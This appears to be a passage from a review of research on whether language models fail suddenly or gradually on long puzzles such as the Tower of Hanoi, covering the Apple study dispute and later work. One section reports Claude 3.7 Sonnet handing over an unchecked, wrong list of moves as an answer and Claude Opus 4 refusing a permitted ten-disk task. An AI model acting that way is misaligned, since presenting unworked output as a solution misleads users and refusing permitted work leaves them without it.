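An experimenter who tests many pairs of levels needs stronger evidence for each. Song and Cai's main grid has four levels of state size (how much the agent has to track) and four levels of dependency (how many conditions its actions depend on), which makes 24 neighbouring pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% significance level by 24, which raises the threshold for T to 3.34. The fall from 90% to 40% with 100 trials would no longer meet it. Song and Cai report that their main results still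 hold after corrections of this kind.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Song and Cai ran 100 trials per setting, using ten variants of each of ten basic problems. If a model's results on variants of the same problem tend to match, the 100 trials provide less information than 100 separate problems would.

Failing this test is no evidence of a gradual decline, and passing it doesn't rule out a constant error rate per step. A constant error rate can lower accuracy by at most 25 points when the solution doubles in length, 38 points when it triples and 47 points when it quadruples.

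It makes more sense to compare the result with what a constant error rate per move predicts for solutions of those lengths. Suppose the 23 and 10 successes out of 25 came from puzzles with eight and nine disks. The ninth disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so a constant error rate would lower success from 92% to about 85%, well above the observed 40%. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for chance variation at both levels rejects a constant error rate with a p-value of about 0.006. In this case, 25 trials per level are enough to reject it, though too few to establish a drop of more than 30 points.

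Small samples can also make the bottom of a curve look flatter than it is. Zero successes in 25 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14% (the upper end of a 95% interval), because a model with that rate has about a 2% chance of failing all 25. If a model scores zero at ten, eleven and twelve disks, its true rate could still be falling from 12% to 8% to 4%. With 100 trials, the upper limit drops to about 4%.

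### How a test can create or hide a cliff

Changing the horizontal axis can move the point where accuracy falls fastest. If a model gets 99.9% of Hanoi moves right, its accuracy on whole puzzles falls fastest at the very beginning when plotted against the number of moves. When plotted against the number of disks, it falls fastest between nine and ten disks, from 60% to 36%. This is because the number of disks is roughly the logarithm of the number of moves, and exponential decay on a logarithmic horizontal axis is always steepest at L0, which here is about 1,000 moves. If the vertical axis is logarithmic instead, the same decay plotted against the number of moves is a straight line with no break.

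When the tested difficulty levels are far apart, a gradual decline can look like a sudden failure. Song and Cai's main grid used state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40. If success fell by 10 percentage points for every extra item, from 100% at size 10 to zero at size 20, this grid would show a 100-point drop between neighbouring levels. A test of every size would show no drop larger than 10 points. A rule that requires a 30-point drop between neighbouring levels would therefore find a breaking point in the first test but not in the second. Song and Cai also ran a finer scan to locate the transition, but a drop between neighbouring levels means little unless the experimenter also reports how far apart the levels are.

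Averaging over unlike problems usually hides sudden failures. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. So a shallow METR curve could come from averaging many abrupt failures that occur at different task lengths.

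Errors in the difficulty scale have a similar blurring effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The Tower of Hanoi doesn't have this problem, because anyone can calculate the exact number of moves.

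Mixing task sets can also create a step in the success rate. In METR's original data, the rate jumps at tasks that take humans about one minute, where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

A cap on answer length will make any model fail suddenly as problems get harder. If each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens and the model can write at most 10,000, a nine-disk solution fits but a ten-disk solution doesn't, even if the model could have worked it out. Ramezanali and colleagues gave each model its maximum output length. They estimate that a 300-action route takes about 2,000 tokens, a small fraction of what the models can handle, although any written reasoning adds to that.

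Choosing a test because it shows a large drop makes collapse look more typical than it is. Song and Cai chose the environment for their confirmatory experiments using a pilot study with ten attempts per level. They required, among other things, that both pilot models show a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency, and only one candidate environment qualified. With ten attempts, 20 points is a difference of two successes. If a model's true success rate were 50% at both levels, chance would produce a drop at least that large about a quarter of the time.

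The main experiments used 100 attempts per setting, so luck in the pilot can't explain the drops in those experiments. But results from an environment chosen this way can't show how common such drops are. Song and Cai report similar patterns in two other environments, which is some evidence that the drops aren't limited to this one.

### Pass or fail, and partial credit

A Tower of Hanoi checker rejects a list of 1,023 moves if any move is wrong. This all-or-nothing scoring was central to an earlier dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score often creates the abruptness. Suppose three models of increasing size get 90%, 95% and 99% of tokens right. On a 50-token answer that must be entirely correct, they succeed 0.5%, 8%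 and 61% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of the answer were wrong, and found that performance then improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero occasionally answered correctly.

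Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper that popularised emergent abilities, replied in a blog post that people often need the exact answer. For example, an answer of 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. Du, Zeng and colleagues replied differently in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by plotting performance against how well each model predicted text instead of against its size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then rose, even when they used continuous scores. So partial credit removes some of the jumps but not all of them.

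The argument only partly applies to rising difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring explains why success on a long problem can be so much lower than accuracy per move, but an 89-point drop from one extra disk needs another explanation.

METR also turns continuous scores into passes and failures. On its hardest research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. On one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 never passed and Opus 4.6 passed every time, but the pass rates don't show how much the underlying score improved.

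Two simple measures keep some of the lost information. The *step of first error* is the position of the first wrong action. The *progress ratio*, which Ramezanali and colleagues use, is k/n, where n is the number of actions in the correct solution and k is the number the model gets right before its first error. For a model that gets 99.9% of Hanoi moves right, the average progress ratio falls much more gently than success does:

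| Disks | Success | Average progress ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 36% | 63% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 24% |

Models that fail for different reasons can still have similar averages. The hypothetical model in the previous section that loses the sixth smallest of nine disks succeeds 0.4% of the time and has an average progress ratio of 19%, close to the twelve-disk row above. The step of first error clearly distinguishes the two models, because the one that loses a disk makes most of its first errors at moves 32 and 96, while the other's first errors are spread over thousands of moves.

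Both measures depend on what counts as an error. If an experimenter compares a model's answer with one reference solution, a legal detour counts as an error. That matters less in Ramezanali and colleagues' mazes, which have no loops. If the experimenter counts only illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a model that moves the smallest disk back and forth forever never makes an error. It is better for this puzzle to record both the first illegal move and the first move that fails to bring the puzzle closer to its goal.

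### A minimum design

To test whether a model fails suddenly or gradually on the Tower of Hanoi, an experimenter could start with a small pilot to find where accuracy falls from about 90% to 10%. The experimenter should then set the pilot results aside and fix the difficulty measure, the levels to test and the rule for identifying a breaking point before collecting new data. At least four or five levels should fall inside the drop. Adding a whole disk is too large a step for this, since the shortest solution grows from 255 moves with eight disks to 511 with nine. Starting a nine-disk puzzle partway through its solution gives any length in between while keeping the number of disks fixed.

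Each level needs about 100 different problems. The standard puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so 100 attempts at the nine-disk puzzle would give little evidence about other nine-disk problems. The experimenter should vary the starting position and give the model several attempts at some of the problems, to see whether it fails at random or always on the same ones. The output limit should be several times longer than the longest answer, including any written reasoning.

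The analysis should report the threshold, the slope and the slope's uncertainty, and compare each drop in accuracy with the drop that a constant error rate per step would produce over the same change in length. It should also identify the step where each failed attempt first went wrong. If the experiment uses several kinds of puzzle, the analysis should report each one separately, including any that showed no large drop. Six levels require 600 problems per model, plus the repeated attempts, and a short program can check them all.

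## The Apple puzzle experiments and the dispute over them

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". They concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way. Critics blamed the tests for the collapse. Both sides got some things wrong, and later experiments with the same puzzles have settled part of the argument.

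The team used puzzles because they distrusted scores on mathematics tests, whose questions may appear in a model's training data. They cited the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but models scored lower, perhaps because their training data included some of the 2024 questions.

### Four puzzles and paired models

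Two of the four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In the third, River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were up to three pairs, and three people when there were more. The fourth, Blocks World, starts with two stacks of lettered blocks and an empty space for a third. The model has to combine the two stacks into one that alternates between their blocks, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack.

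The team mainly compared models with and without written thinking. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways and paired the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying network. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The team analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, after filtering out answers in the wrong format. Simulators accepted any legal route to the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

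The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero, so thinking had only delayed the collapse. The pattern held when the team gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. The version that Shojaee and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

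The team also extracted the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while thinking. On Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, it often found the right answer early and then tried wrong ones. In one two-disk example, it wrote the correct three moves, then went over them six more times. With five to seven disks, later candidates were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost no candidate was right at any stage.

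According to a caption in the later version of the study, accuracy declines gradually up to a critical point and then drops sharply. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (*Communications of the ACM*), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus read the original graph as showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just under 80% of seven-disk Hanoi puzzles and almost no eight-disk ones.

### What constant error can explain

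That drop is too steep for a constant error rate per move. If Claude solved 19 of 25 seven-disk puzzles (76%), the same error rate per move would give about 58% with eight disks. The small sample size doesn't account for the difference. Even if the true success rate with seven disks were only 50%, a constant error rate would predict 25% with eight, and a model with that success rate would solve at most one of 25 puzzles less than 1% of the time.

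The position of the first error is also hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move on eight-disk puzzles typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. The first 127 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are a seven-disk solution with two of the pegs swapped. A model that completes 76% of seven-disk puzzles, and errs at the same rate on eight, should make a mistake by move 50 in only about 10% of its attempts. So the models seem to have made more errors on almost the same moves when those moves were part of a larger puzzle. A limit on how many disks the model can track could cause this, but so could a change of method between seven and eight disks.

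Shojaee and colleagues were more struck by a comparison between ten and twelve disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes erred before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. They thought a model that was applying an algorithm should not fail earlier on the larger puzzle. The shortest solutions to the two puzzles are identical for the first 1,023 moves, so the comparison is a good one in principle. But a constant error rate can easily produce such a pair of attempts. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, 39% of its attempts fail before move 50 and 37% get past move 100, whatever the size of the puzzle.

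Averages would be stronger evidence. If 25 attempts with ten disks reached move 100 on average and 25 attempts with twelve reached only move 50, a constant error rate would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. That would still be modest support, because the team tested several models on four puzzles at many sizes, and a few such reversals would turn up by chance.

Claude also performed unevenly across puzzles. It almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically breaking a rule by the fourth crossing. No single error rate fits both results. If Claude solved 24 of 25 Hanoi attempts and 1 of 25 River Crossing attempts, its error rate would be about 0.1% per Hanoi move and 25% per crossing. This is consistent with the constant-error model, which assumes that the rate stays the same only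 within one kind of problem. The comparison shows only that a crossing was much harder for Claude than a Hanoi move.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had little practice with River Crossing puzzles of more than two pairs because these are rare on the web. They also published part of Claude's thinking on a two-pair puzzle, where it made a different kind of mistake. Claude correctly listed actor 2 and both agents on the left bank, then rejected the position on the mistaken ground that actor 2 was without agent 2. A few moves later, it accepted a crossing that left actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 was on the other side. Both times, it recorded everyone's position correctly but misapplied the rule.

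In another experiment, the team gave the models the standard recursive method for Hanoi, which moves the smaller disks aside to free the largest. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Like Raju and Netrapalli's experiment with supplied instructions, this is evidence that finding a plan wasn't the only difficulty. It doesn't show whether the models lost track of the disks, chose wrong moves or never tried to follow the method.

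Critics suggested that supplying the Hanoi algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. But this time they supplied a search algorithm, which tries each legal move in turn and backs up at dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to solve the puzzle by trial and error. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

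### The comment and Apple's replies

The reply that spread most widely was a short comment, dated 10 June 2025, by Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. It first listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as lead author, under the name "C. Opus, Anthropic". RCR Wireless wrongly attributed the comment to Anthropic itself and issued a correction in *Anthropic fires back*. In a revised version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credits Claude with most of the writing.

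Lawsen later explained that he had meant the comment as obvious satire. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that people regularly submit papers of about that quality to conferences. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke. One of its objections was still correct.

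That objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted the models as failing them. They have since restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer, but they reply that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen's objection about output limits held up less well. In the first version of his comment, he assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the token budget at around seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised version, Lawsen allows ten tokens per move and a single list, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well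 before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop early. He cites a replication in which a model cut its list of moves short to keep the answer from getting too long.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal moves long before the end of the list. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, so early stopping can't explain those errors. Su and colleagues also found the collapse with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and none of the answers reached that limit.

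The comment also raised the point that small errors compound, using an accuracy of 99.99% per token as one example. At that rate, an eight-disk answer would be right 77% of the time, but Claude's eight-disk answers were almost never right.

In reply to critics who blamed compounding, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling at random. R1 still collapsed, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling, and none of the four-block Blocks World puzzles, compared with 44.1%. The team conclude that random sampling doesn't cause the collapse and may even delay it.

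This experiment is weaker than it looks. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the team used one starting position for each puzzle size. A score of zero therefore amounts to about one failed attempt, which is what anyone would expect from a model that fails 82% of the time. Removing the randomness doesn't remove errors, either, because the likeliest token can still be wrong. (The percentages also show that these two scores did not come from exactly 25 samples, which can only give multiples of 4%.)

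Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World test. The models were told to use the fewest moves possible, but the simulator accepts any legal solution. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows, while finding a reasonably short one is easy. The models may therefore have attempted a harder problem than the one they were scored on. Shojaee and colleagues don't address this in their published replies.

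Finally, Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. Writing the program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but it is no evidence that the model can track the disks, because a programmer can write the algorithm without knowing where any disk is after move 200.

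### Why the models wrote less

Reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles got larger, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The drop in reasoning length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call this a scaling limit, because the models failed to use the extra computation available.

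Chan (2025) reran the Hanoi test, read the answers, and offered a simpler explanation in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working through them. Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt ten disks. Chan sees this as good judgement about a tedious task.

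Refusing or offering a program instead might be good judgement, but giving a wrong list as the answer is harder to defend. Still, Chan's observation explains both why thinking dropped and why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since Claude already had the algorithm and wasn't using it. It also means that failures with nine or more disks are little evidence of how many disks Claude could have tracked if it had tried. It doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, because Chan describes this behaviour only from nine. It also doesn't obviously apply to the other three puzzles, whose solutions are far shorter than those of the largest Hanoi puzzles, although Shojaee and colleagues saw thinking fall off in most of their experiments.

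### Playing a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next request started from the resulting position. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, success still fell as disks were added, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks.

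The number of tokens per request also rose with the number of disks, then dropped once the puzzle was too hard. Every answer was short, so the drop can't have come from Gemini avoiding a long answer. But a trial ended at the first mistake, so the averages for large puzzles come mostly from the opening requests, which may have needed less reasoning.

The team also had two copies of Gemini take turns and discuss the puzzle. Performance got worse, and the copies had trouble from four disks onward. They mostly made legal moves but kept going back and forth between the same positions. They still wrote a lot on puzzles they never solved, so accuracy can collapse without a drop in the amount of thinking.

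River Crossing gave very different results. Testing only solvable cases, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. This never separates an actor from their agent, and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With three seats, at most five pairs can cross, and very few sequences work for five. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy plotted against it can fall and then recover.

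Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the 11-move puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. That failure was therefore not common to all reasoning models of the time.

In the Hanoi experiment by Su and colleagues, software showed the model the position after every move and blocked illegal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both with thinking turned off, collapsed at fewer disks in this setup than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated the move it had made there about 40% of the time, even though it could see its full history.

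The models must therefore have been choosing badly among legal moves. Su and colleagues think that models follow a familiar pattern and succeed when that pattern happens to be the solution. A memorised list of moves would help more with writing a complete answer than with continuing from an unusual position, which fits the earlier collapse. But Su and colleagues tested two models on up to eight disks and did not repeat the trials, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

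### Later models on the same puzzles

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) returned to Hanoi and Checker Jumping, testing newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without tools. (Abbé is at both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.) They put the best strategy in the prompt. For Checker Jumping, this was a direct rule that any legal move is correct unless it creates one of certain losing patterns. In their basic method, each call gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position.

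They then added voting, in which the model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead. When the model's quick answers disagree, their full method, LEAD, also has it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping.

| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
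|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The reasoning models in the original Apple study collapsed at about four checkers per side, or 24 moves. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved most puzzles with 17 per side. The gain comes from a newer model, a better algorithm and a great deal of outside help, but these results don't show how much each contributed. On the Tower of Hanoi, another team had already completed a million steps without an error by using one model call per move, with voting.

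The voting column shows no single size at which GPT-5.2 starts to fail. As the puzzle grew from 13 to 17 checkers per side, the model scored 20%, 100%, 0%, 96% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so chance can't explain the swings, and neither can an error rate that is the same for every move. A tester who tried only two of these sizes could have found near-perfect performance (14 and 16) or total failure (15 and 17).

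Pushkin and Abbé also sorted the errors of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, into wrong moves and wrong updates to the position. On Hanoi, it mostly chose the wrong move. On Checker Jumping, it usually chose a good move but then wrote the new board incorrectly, often leaving one checker out of a long row of the same colour. They suspect the notation causes these errors, since Hanoi disks have individual numbers but the checkers are a string of identical letters. Numbering the checkers might remove many of the errors, though they haven't tested this.

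The Hanoi finding fits Su and colleagues' result, since showing models the position won't help much if they mostly go wrong in choosing moves. Calling the model once per move worked better for Pushkin and Abbé, perhaps because they gave it the strategy and removed the history, whereas Su and colleagues kept the whole history.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in July that a training quirk in now-obsolete models had caused the Apple results, and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He cited no scores and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. In the same article, Kambhampati agreed that newer models get further but said the improvement is uneven. He thinks the models have absorbed more examples of what correct steps look like but mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithms. Neither he nor Bubeck said how many disks or checkers a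 model released in 2026 can handle unaided.

The number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi hardly matters if a model can run code. Even the models of early 2025 could write the standard program, and running it produces all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk solution.

### What remains of the claim

The Hanoi collapse was real. Several teams found it at around eight disks in different models, and neither the token limit nor a constant error rate explains it. Chan thinks the Apple study overclaimed but grants that language models may be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand without error. The models of 2025 had learned a general method for the puzzle but could not reliably apply it for a few hundred moves.

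Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. For someone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure, that reliability matters more than whether it counts as reasoning.

The larger claim, that collapse shows a lack of general reasoning, depends on what general reasoning requires. Marcus sees the results as another case of neural networks failing outside the range of their training data, and notes that conventional programs have solved Hanoi since about 1957. Chan replies that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a script instead. If general reasoning required writing out every move correctly, most people would lack it too. A better test is whether a model's methods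 carry over to problems that matter. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. That is strong evidence against treating a collapse on puzzles as a fundamental barrier for this type of system, though it doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned well in 2025.

The Apple experiments offer only indirect evidence about whether the models had a coherent representation of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' internal activity and worked from their answers and written thinking. They and later teams also found different kinds of errors. Claude misapplied a rule to a correct list of who was on each bank, o4-mini dropped a checker while copying out the board, and models that could see every disk still got stuck in loops. Only the dropped checker is clearly a failure to keep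 track of the state, but all three errors score zero when puzzles are graded as a whole.

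## Which kinds of problem produce a sharp drop and which a steady decline

Researchers have plotted accuracy curves for dozens of problems besides the Apple puzzles, from adding lists of numbers to colouring graphs. As the problem gets bigger, some curves decline steadily, some drop suddenly, and a few rise. Researchers' labels for the curves don't always match the measured accuracies.

### Mazes with keys and doors

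Ramezanali and colleagues gave models written descriptions of mazes that listed which rooms are connected by open doors, which doors are locked, and where each key is. The model has to list the actions that take Bob to Alice, including picking up and using keys, and it succeeds only if its list matches the correct route exactly. The main test used 40-by-40 grids with two keys, 40 mazes for each route length, and five attempts at each maze.

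The team report a universal collapse, but the formula they fitted, exp(−L/L0), describes a smooth decline. The decay length L0 ranged from 85.7 actions for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. These figures correspond to getting about 98.8% and 54% of actions right. The fitted formula gives these success rates:

| Actions in the route | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
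|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 4% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 79% | 0% |
| 40 | 63% | 0% |
| 80 | 39% | 0% |
| 160 | 15% | 0% |

Each extra action lowers Gemini's success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the drop is largest on the shortest routes. Llama's success rate falls to almost nothing within a few actions because it gets nearly half of them wrong, so its fast decline reflects a high error rate rather than a threshold. "Collapse" here means only that success eventually gets close to zero. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open models, which the team added later, showed the same pattern.

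Gemini's success rate may decline less smoothly than the formula predicts. In a separate experiment with the same settings, Gemini solved over 70% of mazes with routes of 40 to 60 actions, whereas the formula predicts about 56%. If Gemini does better than the formula at these lengths, it must do worse at others, so its success rate probably stays high at first and then falls faster than an exponential.

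The errors don't look like random slips either. Models mostly left out necessary actions, for instance by failing to fetch a key or by jumping between two rooms with no door between them. They rarely invented rooms or facts. They were also much more likely to go wrong at step 5 of an 80-step maze than at step 5 of a 20-step maze. Success can still fall roughly exponentially with route length if the total risk over a route grows in proportion to its length.

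Success depends on more than route length. On routes of 40 to 60 actions, adding as many misleading facts as useful ones cut Gemini's success rate from over 70% to about 20%. For a 50-action route, that is equivalent to raising the error rate per action from 0.7% to 3.2%. Adding locked doors also lowered every model's performance, but shuffling the order of the facts made almost no difference.

### Sums, Sudoku and the context window

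Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on 44 kinds of problem. A program generated new problems for each test, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. The team sort the accuracy curves into two groups. On arithmetic and sorting, accuracy declines in a straight line as the problems get harder. On Sudoku and N-Queens, it stays fairly stable up to a threshold and then drops. (In N-Queens, the player places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no queen attacks another.)

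The straight line is consistent with the exponential curve for mazes, because an exponential curve bends very little until it has fallen a long way. Suppose a model handles each number in a list correctly 99.7% of the time. It gets 97.6% of lists of 8 numbers right, 89.7% of lists of 36 and 82.5% of lists of 64. Those three points lie within half a percentage point of a straight line.

The evidence for a Sudoku threshold is weaker. Models solved 80–90% of 4-by-4 grids and under 10% of 9-by-9 grids. But the larger grid has 81 cells instead of 16, and each cell is also harder to fill. It has nine possible digits instead of four, and it shares a row, column or block with 20 other cells instead of 7. Results from two sizes so far apart can't show whether accuracy drops suddenly or gradually between them.

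An error in a worked example also casts doubt on the N-Queens results. The paper presents a board by GPT-5 as a correct ten-queen solution, with all 45 pairs of queens checked. But the queens at (row, column) positions (1,1) and (9,9) attack each other along a diagonal. The queens at (4,2) and (8,6) do too, as do those at (7,4) and (10,7), so either the checker or the write-up is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues propose that the threshold depends on a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. They put it at roughly

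0.7 × log₂(context length) reasoning steps.

The formula predicts failure at about 12 steps for a window of 128,000 tokens and 14 for a window of a million. This can't be right if a step means one move or one digit. The 9-by-9 grids had 30 to 50 empty cells, and the paper describes the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, filling in 28 of them correctly and making 89 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. If a step means one disk, the unit the team uses for Hanoi difficulty when comparing puzzles, the formula predicts failure at around 12 disks, but most open models failed at six.

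Models don't fill their context windows, and GPT-5 averaged about 4,500 output tokens on the hardest problems, around 1% of its window. The formula would make sense for a model that did fill its window by trying every possibility. If each guess leaves about 2.7 options and the model spends one token on each position it reaches, it can search 0.7 × log₂(C) guesses deep before it fills a window of C tokens.

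Experiments that vary the amount of text separately also count against the idea that more text causes the decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the decline came from the number of dependent steps. The paper tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with their normal history, with a compressed history, and with irrelevant text added. Adding text lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster as tasks got longer, whereas compression did. Going by the fitted slopes, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one length would succeed 72% of the time at twice that length with a normal history, 73% with added text and 67% with compression.

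Models do worse when they have to read very long inputs, and the decline can be sharp or steady. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mixed set of tasks stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 until the input filled 40% of the context window, then fell to about 0.3 by 50%. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a similar amount each time the input doubled. Beyond that, some dropped abruptly. Neither result can explain failures on Sudoku, since the whole puzzle fits in 81 characters.

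### Nine puzzles on one ladder

Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of the Apple puzzles, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They arranged each puzzle in five or six levels of difficulty and tried to make a level mean the same thing for every puzzle. Averaged over everything, the pass rate fell fastest between levels 3 and 4, and on individual puzzles the drop often exceeded 50%. The table shows how uneven the results were. (In the Water Jug puzzle, the player measures out an exact amount of water using two jugs of fixed size.)

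| Puzzle | Levels every model solved | What happened after that |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1–2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Water Jug | 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and no model passed level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1–2 | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed through level 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1–3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | None | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro passed level 1 |

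These results can't show how steeply any one model fails. Utsho and colleagues chart a single outcome (a pass, a wrong answer, or no usable answer) for each model at each level of each puzzle. If each outcome comes from one attempt, a model's accuracy at each level is either 0% or 100%, so even a model whose true success rate declines gradually will seem to fail all at once. With six models, a 50-point drop in the average means three more failed.

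The test's design also makes a sudden drop more likely. Utsho and colleagues define level 5 as beyond the usual capacity of reasoning models, and they set a token limit high enough for the easier levels but don't raise it for the harder ones. Models may therefore have run out of tokens on some of the harder problems. The team count unfinished and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. These made up nearly half of Kimi K2's outcomes, while GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the time and almost always gave a finished, readable answer when it failed.

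On long puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, models moved disks that weren't on top of a peg or repeated moves in a loop. On Sudoku, satisfiability and graph colouring, they often stated the rules correctly and then gave an answer that broke one. On River Crossing and Checker Jumping, they made moves that were unsafe or led to a dead end. Writing more did not reliably help on any of these puzzles. Utsho and colleagues conclude that models get furthest on puzzles with a repeating pattern, less far when many constraints interact, and often least far when there are many possible moves.

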